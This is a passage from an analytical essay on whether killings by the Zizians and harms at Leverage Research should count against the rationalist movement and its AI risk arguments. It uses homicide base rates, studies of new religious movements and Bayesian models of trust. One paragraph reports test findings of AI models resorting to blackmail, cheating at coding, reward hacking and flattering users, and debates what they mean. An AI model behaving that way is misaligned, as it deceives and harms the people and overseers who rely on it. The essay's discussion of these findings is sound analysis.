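If the count of six is right and the community has 10,000 people, the same rate among the Bay Area's roughly 7.7 million residents would have produced about 4,600 such groups since 2009. If the community has 50,000 people, the figure is about 920. There could be hundreds of these groups in the Bay Area, since most odd households of five or ten people never come to anyone's attention, but thousands is hard to believe. The rationalist community therefore probably produces more of them than the general population.

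But comparing rationalists with the general population is a weak test, because most Bay Area residents are not young adults who moved there to live with strangers and change how they think. A drama school or a meditation centre might also look bad in that comparison.

### The homicide calculation

Homicides are easier to count than cults because police forces report them under a fairly stable definition. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives national murder rates of 6.6 per 100,000 people in 2022, 6.0 in 2023, 5.1 in 2024 and 4.1 in 2025. The average is about 5.5, for which 5 is a convenient approximation.

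At a yearly rate of 5 homicides per 100,000 people, the expected number over four years is 2 in a population of 10,000 and 10 in a population of 50,000. Members of LaSota's circle allegedly killed four people in a period of that length. That would be twice the expected number if there are 10,000 rationalists, and less than half of it if there are 50,000.

The national rate counts homicide victims, but the question here is about killers. This makes little difference because the two numbers are close nationally. In 2025, police forces that send the FBI detailed incident data recorded 15,522 homicide victims and 17,285 known offenders, using a slightly wider definition of homicide.

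It matters much more that rationalists are not a cross-section of Americans. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* finds that about 88% of the blog's readers have at least a bachelor's degree, against 36% of a sample of the US public. Its author relied heavily on AI-written code and says to be suspicious of the results, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be a mistake.

Educated people are much less likely to die by homicide. *Trends in Suicides and Homicides in 21st Century America* covers more than 11 million deaths. Homicide caused about 0.2% of deaths among people with advanced education and 1.1% among the least educated. Part of this gap is due to age, because nearly 30% of the homicide victims were under 25 and many were too young to have finished a degree. The data also cover victims, not killers, and give shares of deaths instead of yearly rates. They justify trying a lower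 rate in the calculation, but they don't show how much lower it should be.

| Assumed homicides per 100,000 people a year | Expected in four years among 10,000 people | Expected in four years among 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 |

At a rate of 1 per 100,000, the four alleged victims are ten times the number expected in the smaller population and twice the number expected in the larger one. So a defender who says that rationalists kill fewer people than average is comparing them with very different people.

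Other adjustments would help the defender. Astral Codex Ten readers are about 88% male, and their mean age is 38, compared with 50 in the public sample. Young men commit far more homicides than women or older people. The four-year period is also unfair to the rationalists, because it was chosen to fit the killings. From 2009 to 2025, a constant population of 10,000 would have 1.7 homicides at the lowest rate in the table. Four homicides would then be a little over twice the expected number, rather than ten times.

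The comparison may also make the community look better than it is. The expected figures include every kind of homicide, such as killings in drunken fights and of wives by their husbands, but the count of four alleged victims includes only deaths that reporters have connected with rationalists. If a LessWrong reader in Ohio killed his brother over money, probably nobody would record it as a rationalist killing, and nobody has searched court records for such cases.

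### Four deaths, one circle

Even with an accurate homicide rate, the calculation would be unreliable, because the usual formula for rare events assumes that each one happens independently. All four deaths trace to the same cluster of about a dozen people around LaSota, and shared friends, guns and court cases allegedly connect them. If the expected number of deaths is 0.4, the formula puts the chance of four or more at about 1 in 1,300, which would be strong evidence of an unusually high rate among rationalists only if the deaths were independent.

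If the whole series counts as one event, the chance of at least one such event is about one in three. That figure is too high, because it is the chance of an ordinary homicide, and a series of linked killings in three states is very unusual in any population.

One event is still almost useless for estimating a rate. The 95% confidence interval around a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so a community like this one might typically produce such a circle once in forty similar periods, or five times in each. If LaSota had never moved to California, the known number of killings might well be zero, and the same calculation would make the rationalists look unusually peaceful.

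### Seminars, start-ups and new religions

Comparisons with similar movements are more useful than comparisons with the whole country, but each part of the community needs a different one.

CFAR's workshops most resemble the self-improvement courses that have flourished in California since the 1960s. The Esalen Institute, a retreat centre at Big Sur, became known for encounter groups, in which participants told each other frankly what they felt. In 1971, Werner Erhard launched est, an intensive two-weekend training, in San Francisco. Brennan cites Esalen and Circling, a present-day practice in which people describe how they are experiencing one another, as evidence that groups outside the rationalist community also become obsessed with the workings of the mind.

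A few Californian groups of this kind did become violent. Synanon began as a drug rehabilitation programme and became a commune whose members confronted one another for hours in a group exercise called the Game. In 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of a lawyer who had won a case against Synanon. He survived. Synanon shows that a Californian group could combine long psychological sessions with violence decades before LessWrong, but neither Synanon nor LaSota's circle can show how common such groups are.

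Leverage Research is closer to a live-in start-up, such as those in the Bay Area's hacker houses, with many hours of amateur psychology added. Nobody can say whether Leverage was unusually harmful for a place where people both lived and worked, because nobody knows how many residents of hacker houses leave them badly harmed.

The Zizians are best compared with new religious movements, which scholars have studied much more carefully. Research on violence in these movements has focused on five cases: Aum Shinrikyo, Heaven's Gate, the Peoples Temple, the Order of the Solar Temple and the Branch Davidians. Some scholars add a sixth, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God in Uganda. People have founded thousands of new religions in the past century, so these cases are well under 1% of the total.

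The Zizians are one violent group out of perhaps six, or about 17%. The comparison with the 1% figure is faulty for two reasons. First, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. Second, the list of five or six religions consists of notorious cases, most with dozens or hundreds of deaths, and might leave out a sect accused of killing four people. Studies of less famous groups have found more violence, including murders by members of a Hare Krishna community in West Virginia.

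The same research gives little reason to think that dangerous groups can be identified in advance. James R. Lewis, a sociologist who edited a collection of studies on the subject, had belonged in the 1970s to 3HO, a spiritual movement based on yoga. It had a charismatic leader, expected a new age and took over much of its members' social lives. Analysts had considered these features essential for a new religion to become violent, but 3HO didn't become violent. Lewis proposed that violence comes from growing polarisation between a group and its opponents, but admitted that this model doesn't reliably predict violence either. This suggests that expecting AI to transform the world, or even following a charismatic blogger, is poor evidence that a group will kill anyone.

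### Which groups become known

Any count of strange or harmful groups includes only those that somebody noticed, and some are much easier to notice than others. At the FBI's rate for 2025, about 14,000 Americans were murdered that year, and few of those deaths received national coverage. When an angry tenant kills a landlord, it is usually local news. The attack on Lind became an international story because of the sword, the theory about brain hemispheres and the connection with AI.

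The choice of label also affects the result. LaSota's friends were vegans, anarchists and mostly transgender, as well as current or former rationalists. Dividing four deaths by the millions of American vegans gives a very small rate. "Rationalist" refers to one of the smallest populations among these labels, so it gives one of the highest rates. It may still be the right label, but choosing it requires a reason other than the rate, such as evidence that rationalist ideas or institutions contributed to the killings.

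Rationalists also write about their own failures at great length. Much of what outsiders know about these groups comes from accounts by people in or near the community, such as Jessica Taylor's post about MIRI, Zoe Curzi's essay on Leverage and Anna Salamon's list of psychotic episodes. An ordinary company would probably have settled such complaints privately and asked everyone to sign a confidentiality agreement. Counting cases from public accounts will therefore make a community that discusses its problems openly look worse than one that has the same problems but keeps them private.

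Defenders can overstate this point. The detailed accounts of Leverage appeared two years after it broke up, its members had been asked to sign an agreement about disclosure, and Brennan still can't name every group. Rationalists may therefore publish more than most communities and still leave a good deal unpublished.

A fair comparison would start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. CFAR could provide one, since roughly 1,900 people attended its longer programmes. Researchers could find out how many later joined a high-demand group, had a breakdown or were charged with a violent crime, and ask the same about people of similar age and education who went on meditation retreats or joined start-up programmes in the same years. They would learn almost nothing about murder, which is too rare to study in a group of 1,900, but they might learn quite a lot about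 breakdowns and groups like Leverage.

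## When does a splinter group's conduct count against the wider movement?

Suppose somebody tracked CFAR's 1,900 alumni and found that they joined high-demand groups twice as often as people who had gone on meditation retreats. Anyone thinking of attending a workshop should care about that. Whether it should change anyone's mind about AI depends on why they thought AI was dangerous, and particularly on how much they relied on rationalists' judgment.

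### Taking someone's word

Logic textbooks usually treat an attack on the speaker, called an *ad hominem*, as a fallacy, because a claim doesn't become false when a bad person makes it. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, agrees but adds that people accept many claims on somebody's word, which is sensible only if they think the speaker is competent, sincere and fair to opposing evidence. Learning that the speaker lacks one of these qualities is a good reason to give their word less weight and look for confirmation elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

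Someone who sets out premises and reasoning is asking for less trust, since hearers can check the steps. A valid proof stays valid even if its author is a murderer. But Aikin accepts that character can still matter when an argument is too long or technical for most people to check, or when hearers have to trust the arguer not to have left out inconvenient evidence. The case for expecting an AI catastrophe is often like this. A reader of the Sequences is trusting Yudkowsky to have mentioned the good objections, so critics can fairly ask about his judgement and that of the people around him.

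*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* goes further and denies that the fallacy exists. One of its examples is a fur-industry executive's letter about Brigitte Bardot, who had come to Canada to campaign against the seal hunt. The letter listed her French convictions for inciting hatred. This did nothing to defend the hunt, but the press had covered her appeal mainly because she was famous and had reported no arguments for it, so her standing was a fair target. Yudkowsky also gets attention partly because of who he is, but he has published his reasons at great length, and a critic who attacks only his standing hasn't answered them.

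Guilt by association requires one more step than an ordinary personal attack, because the critic must show that something LaSota or Geoff Anders did bears on how far other people can be trusted.

### Four tests

To judge whether a splinter group's conduct counts against the wider movement, it helps to ask whether the movement controlled the group, endorsed it, taught the doctrine the group acted on, or ignored warnings about it.

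Each "yes" supports a different complaint. If the movement controlled the group, its leaders are answerable for what the group did. If it endorsed the group, that casts doubt on the leaders' values or their judgement of people. If the group acted on the movement's doctrine as taught, its conduct counts against the doctrine. If the movement ignored warnings, that counts against the way it is run. In the table, "the movement" means the rationalist community and the organisations it founded.

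| Test | Leverage Research | The Zizians |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No. Anders ran it with his own staff and donors. | No. CFAR could bar LaSota only from its own events. |
| Endorsement | Slight. Some rationalists worked there, but LessWrong's readers doubted its theory from the start. | No. A rationalist published a warning about the circle in 2019. |
| Teaching | Little. Connection Theory was Anders's own, though CFAR also practised debugging. | Partly. The decision theory and the sense of enormous stakes came from Yudkowsky, but the rule against surrender did not. |
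| Ignored warnings | Partly. Rumours circulated from 2018, but the detailed accounts came after the break-up. | Partly. A committee overruled Anna Salamon about LaSota, and CFAR later stopped inviting her. |

The effective altruists endorsed Leverage more than the rationalists did, since they let it host their early conferences. Leverage's donors also had some control over it, because they could have stopped funding it. For the AI safety field of 2026, the answer to nearly all of these questions is no. A university researcher who tests language models, for example, did not fund Leverage, invite LaSota to anything or teach her decision theory.

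The hardest test to apply to the Zizians is whether the movement's teaching was responsible for what they did. A reasonable rule is that an act counts against a doctrine if someone who accepted all of it, including its limits, would have had reason to commit the act. LaSota's circle had to add the idea that surrender is never valid and drop Yudkowsky's advice to distrust clever arguments for doing something terrible, so by this rule their acts mostly don't count against his teaching.

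But a teacher should also think about how people are likely to misread him. New Humanist points out that the community encourages people to break taboos and push thought experiments to extremes. It compares this to a philosophy degree, where the habit is essential, and says the damage comes when people carry it into everyday life. Philosophy students mostly go home to people who don't share the habit, whereas some of the people around LaSota lived together on boats and in trucks.

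CFAR's record on warnings looks a little better compared with the police's. Read repeats a second-hand account that officers met LaSota at the scene of the 2022 attack on Curtis Lind, knew there was a warrant for her arrest, and let her go because she said she needed a hospital. If the account is right, the police missed a better chance to stop her than CFAR ever had.

### How far a belief should move

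Probability theory can show how much an association ought to matter. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, start from the rule that evidence should strengthen a belief if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false, and weaken the belief if it is less likely. They measure how informative the evidence is by the ratio of these two likelihoods, so evidence that is equally likely either way should not change the belief, however shocking it is.

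Whether future AI is dangerous has no obvious effect on whether a few people in Vallejo attack their landlord. If the killings are equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is one, and a reader who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% before hearing about them should still put it at 20% afterward.

The answer is different for a reader whose belief rests partly on trust. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that rationalists are reliable judges of this subject. She puts the danger at 30% if they are reliable and at 5% if they aren't, since unreliable people are sometimes right and she may have a few other reasons for concern. Her overall estimate is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

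If an unreliable community is twice as likely as a reliable one to produce killings like these, her trust should fall from 60% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 2), or about 43%. Her belief in the danger then becomes 0.43 × 30% + 0.57 × 5%, or about 16%. It changes because she has learned something about the people she was relying on, even though she has learned nothing about AI.

A third reader also starts at 20% but has looked at a lot of evidence from other sources. He would put the danger at 22% if rationalists are reliable and 17% if they aren't. The same news lowers his estimate only to about 19%.

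| How much likelier the event is if the community is unreliable | Trust afterwards | Belief resting heavily on the community | Belief resting mostly on other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Twice as likely | 43% | 16% | 19% |
| Five times as likely | 23% | 11% | 18% |

All these numbers are invented, and the ratio, which matters most, is the hardest to estimate. With only one circle of killers as evidence, nobody can say how often reliable and unreliable communities produce one. The ratio also depends on what "unreliable" means. A person can easily fail to spot a dangerous guest and still think clearly about machine learning, or the reverse. That's a reason to keep the ratio fairly low, though probably not at exactly one.

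If a critic counts Leverage as a separate event, it should add less evidence than the first case, because Leverage and LaSota's circle recruited from the same small pool of ambitious young people, in the same expensive region and partly in the same years. Doubling the ratio again, to four, would lower the belief that rests heavily on trust to about 12%, but this assumes that the two events are independent once reliability is taken into account.

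The model also limits how far a partly reliable source can move a belief. Hahn and colleagues show that the limit holds even if the evidence the source reports is overwhelming, because the hearer can never rule out that the report is wrong. Someone who trusts rationalists at 60% shouldn't become nearly certain of extinction on their word alone, no matter how confident they sound.

Ordinary people seem to reason roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues about matters such as whether a drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students considered both the evidence and the source, and gave particularly high ratings when both were good.

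*Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) tested a much cruder appeal to association, the argument that something is bad because Hitler did it. Across three experiments, people's ratings of how convincing the argument was closely matched what Bayes' theorem prescribed, given their own probability estimates or the frequencies they were shown. People can therefore weigh an association sensibly when they have some idea of the probabilities, which a headline about an "AI murder cult" doesn't give them.

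### Evidence from outside the community

By late 2026 there are plenty of reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on trusting anyone in Berkeley. The most direct come from tests in which some models cheated or schemed.

Some of the tests come from the AI companies, which aren't fully independent of the rationalists. Ara, a Catalan newspaper, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly once led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts, and that Anthropic has similar connections. These ties matter less for an experiment than for an opinion, because if a company describes its method, people who have never heard of LessWrong can repeat the test and check the result.

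They can also dispute what the result means. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) review the cases that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite in the online appendix to their book. These include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating at coding, and several models choosing to let a person die in a scenario invented by Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in these cases. Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail and cheating are very human, that such behaviour is rare, and that none of it suggests AI will kill everyone. They accept that flattery of users and "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure of its success, are plausible sources of future risk.

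Their essay shows how to criticise the rationalists without guilt by association. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology. The comparison is rude, but they give reasons for it and say it would be unfair to dismiss the two men simply by calling them religious leaders. They open the essay by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world, and they published it on the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded. By Aikin's standard, this conflict of interest is a reason to check their claims elsewhere, but it doesn't make the claims wrong. A rationalist who dismissed them because of it would be making the same mistake as critics who dismiss the rationalists by association.

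Many AI researchers with no tie to the community are also worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had made their names before LessWrong existed, and both warn that AI could cause human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has roots in the rationalist community, but probably few of the respondents do.

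Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), on the news site The Paypers, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In a poll TheZvi cited in autumn 2026, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

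Such wide concern no longer depends on one community, but it doesn't prove that the danger is real. Most people in the poll have probably never studied the question, and some will have picked up their fears from films, or indirectly from Yudkowsky. AI safety groups campaigned for laws of this kind, and a legislator can vote to require incident reports without expecting extinction. The researchers know far more about AI than the public does, but nobody has a good record of forecasting events like this one.

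Outside evidence from tests shows fairly directly that AI models sometimes cheat or deceive. The claim that a superintelligent system would almost certainly kill everyone still rests heavily on arguments that rationalists developed, so a reader who comes to distrust the rationalists should lose more confidence in that claim than in the first.

### The critics' four arguments

The argument that alarming talk can push unstable listeners to violence doesn't depend on guilt by association, and it could be right even if every rationalist were blameless. The attack on Sam Altman's house is much better evidence for it than the Zizian killings are. The argument gives people who see signs of danger a reason to word their warnings carefully, because panic can also hurt people, but it can't justify staying silent.

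People who worry about AI were less willing than the general public to endorse the attack on Altman's house. Transformer found that AI circles were quick to condemn it, while many people on Reddit and Instagram were delighted and one asked how to support a bail fund. A LessWrong essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, distinguishes the force behind a law, which people can foresee and avoid by following known rules, from violence that they can't foresee or avoid. With that distinction, somebody can demand very strict laws on AI without endorsing a firebombing.

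The argument from repeated cults is about rationalists' reliability, so the calculation applies to it. It gives a reader some reason to trust rationalists less, but how much less is a guess. If Read is right that rationalists are too easily persuaded by clever arguments, the same weakness should show up in their other beliefs. Checking their past predictions would then be a much better test than counting their cults, because there are far more predictions and most of them are about subjects outside the community's own social life.

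The critics are partly right about responsibility. CFAR deserves blame for how it handled Brent Dill, and established rationalists deserve some for failing to support vulnerable newcomers. By the four tests, the wider movement deserves little blame for Leverage's conduct and only a modest share for the Zizians'. None of this affects whether the movement's warnings about AI are true.

The credibility argument is strongest against proposals that require a lot of trust. MIRI wants governments to stop AI development altogether, which would cause enormous losses if its forecast were wrong, so lawmakers should look hard at the forecasters. But their record on AI is more relevant than their acquaintances. Barnett and colleagues attack that record, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers could make such capable systems behave in a friendly way.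 Requiring companies to report serious incidents takes much less trust, because the rule is worth having even if the danger is quite small, and the reports would give lawmakers evidence of their own.

### Luigi Mangione and other movements

New Humanist anticipates the objection that the Zizians were a handful of people who mostly knew one another and so reveal little about anyone else. It cites Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, as evidence that the online community influences people well beyond LaSota's circle.

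Mangione did have some interest in rationalism and effective altruism, which the Los Angeles Times (2024) lists among his enthusiasms, along with self-improvement. But he also followed Joe Rogan, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on X. The Intercept (2024) found a book by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in his reading history, as well as at least three books on managing pain, which seem more relevant to an attack on a health insurer than rationalist writing does. He had also praised a book by the blogger Tim Urban as one of the most important philosophical texts of the century. Urban responded to Mangione's arrest with "very much not the point of the book".

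The Independent's *The very online ‘gray tribe’ philosophy of alleged UnitedHealthcare killer Luigi Mangione* says that Mangione followed Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of developing AI without restraint. Read found that he also followed Sam Altman. If following someone online is enough to make a movement answerable, then AI safety's opponents and OpenAI are as answerable for Mangione as AI safety is. The Independent's writer, who spent years on the edge of the rationalist subculture, does think Mangione belonged to that world. But a reprint of the article, *The 'grey tribe' leanings of alleged murderer Mangione*, says there was "little evidence that this worldview inspired Thompson's killing, at least directly".

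By the four tests, Mangione's link to the rationalist movement is very weak. No rationalist organisation is known to have controlled him, endorsed the shooting or had any warning of it, and nobody has identified a rationalist doctrine that recommends killing insurance executives. New Humanist used him as evidence that the pattern extends beyond LaSota's friends, and without him it has much less evidence for that claim.

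Broad labels make it easier to blame a wider movement for a splinter group's conduct. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains an acronym that groups rationalists and effective altruists with transhumanists, who want to enhance human bodies and minds, and with people who want to settle outer space. A label that covers more movements is more likely to include somebody who has done something terrible.

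The tests don't always clear a movement. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud in 2023, counts much more against effective altruism than LaSota does against the rationalists. The movement's leaders taught that some people could do the most good by getting rich and giving the money away, and they held him up as an example. *Time* reported in 2023 that some of them had heard warnings about him years earlier. These facts count heavily against the leaders' judgement of people and somewhat against the teaching, but they don't change the evidence that bed nets prevent malaria.

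The Catholic Church does badly on control and on warnings, because bishops had authority over abusive priests and moved some of them to new parishes after complaints. Catholics who had relied on the bishops' moral judgement had good reason to rely on it less. But the scandal did not make any argument for the existence of God better or worse, and most atheists would probably agree. Anyone who accepts this about the Church, or who thinks LaSota's veganism does not weaken the case for veganism, should apply the same rule to arguments about AI.

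### Disowning

Defenders of a movement can make the opposite mistake and say that the people who did harm never really belonged. By that definition, no member could ever do harm. The philosopher Antony Flew called this the "no true Scotsman" move. Somebody insists that no Scotsman would do such a thing, hears of one who has, and answers that the culprit can't have been a true Scotsman.

LaSota clearly belonged to the movement for a while. She had moved to California because of the risk from AI, and according to Read, she grew disillusioned after somebody senior at CFAR told her she would probably be "net negative" for work on AI, meaning that she would do more harm than good. That verdict would only have mattered so much to someone who had taken the cause seriously. The movement has a better case for disowning Leverage, because Anders brought his own theory and never answered to the rationalists,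 but many of his recruits were rationalists.

A simple check is to use the same boundary for credit and for blame. Rationalists like to mention that people in their community took Covid seriously early, without asking whether each one had attended a workshop. If a blogger who was right about the virus counts as one of them, then a blogger who spent years at the edge of CFAR and went badly wrong does too.

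Expelling someone partly excuses an organisation for what that person does later. Once CFAR had stopped inviting LaSota, nobody could reasonably think it approved of her later conduct. But an organisation that removes somebody at the first serious sign of trouble deserves more credit than one that waits for a public outcry, as CFAR did with Dill.

If an organisation stops inviting people, that doesn't excuse its earlier choices to admit them, teach them and perhaps introduce them to others who later got hurt. It also doesn't settle what the organisation owes to others afterwards, such as telling outsiders why the invitations stopped.

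Bad criticism makes it more tempting for a movement to disown a splinter group. Aikin says that when opponents insult them, people on every side of politics infer that the opponents have no better arguments, and so their own case must be strong. A rationalist who reads "death cult" in a headline may well feel more confident in their views about AI, though the headline is no evidence either way. Aikin also cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology. Readers who already had a view became more extreme if they saw hostile comments beneath the article.

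He thinks people are poor judges of their own side here, much as football fans see more fouls by the other team. Critics will feel sure that the Zizians are relevant, and rationalists will feel just as sure that they aren't. It would help if rationalists wrote down what they knew about a troubling person before it was clear how things would turn out, because it is much easier to decide afterwards that the person was never one of them. The anonymous 2019 warning about LaSota partly did this.
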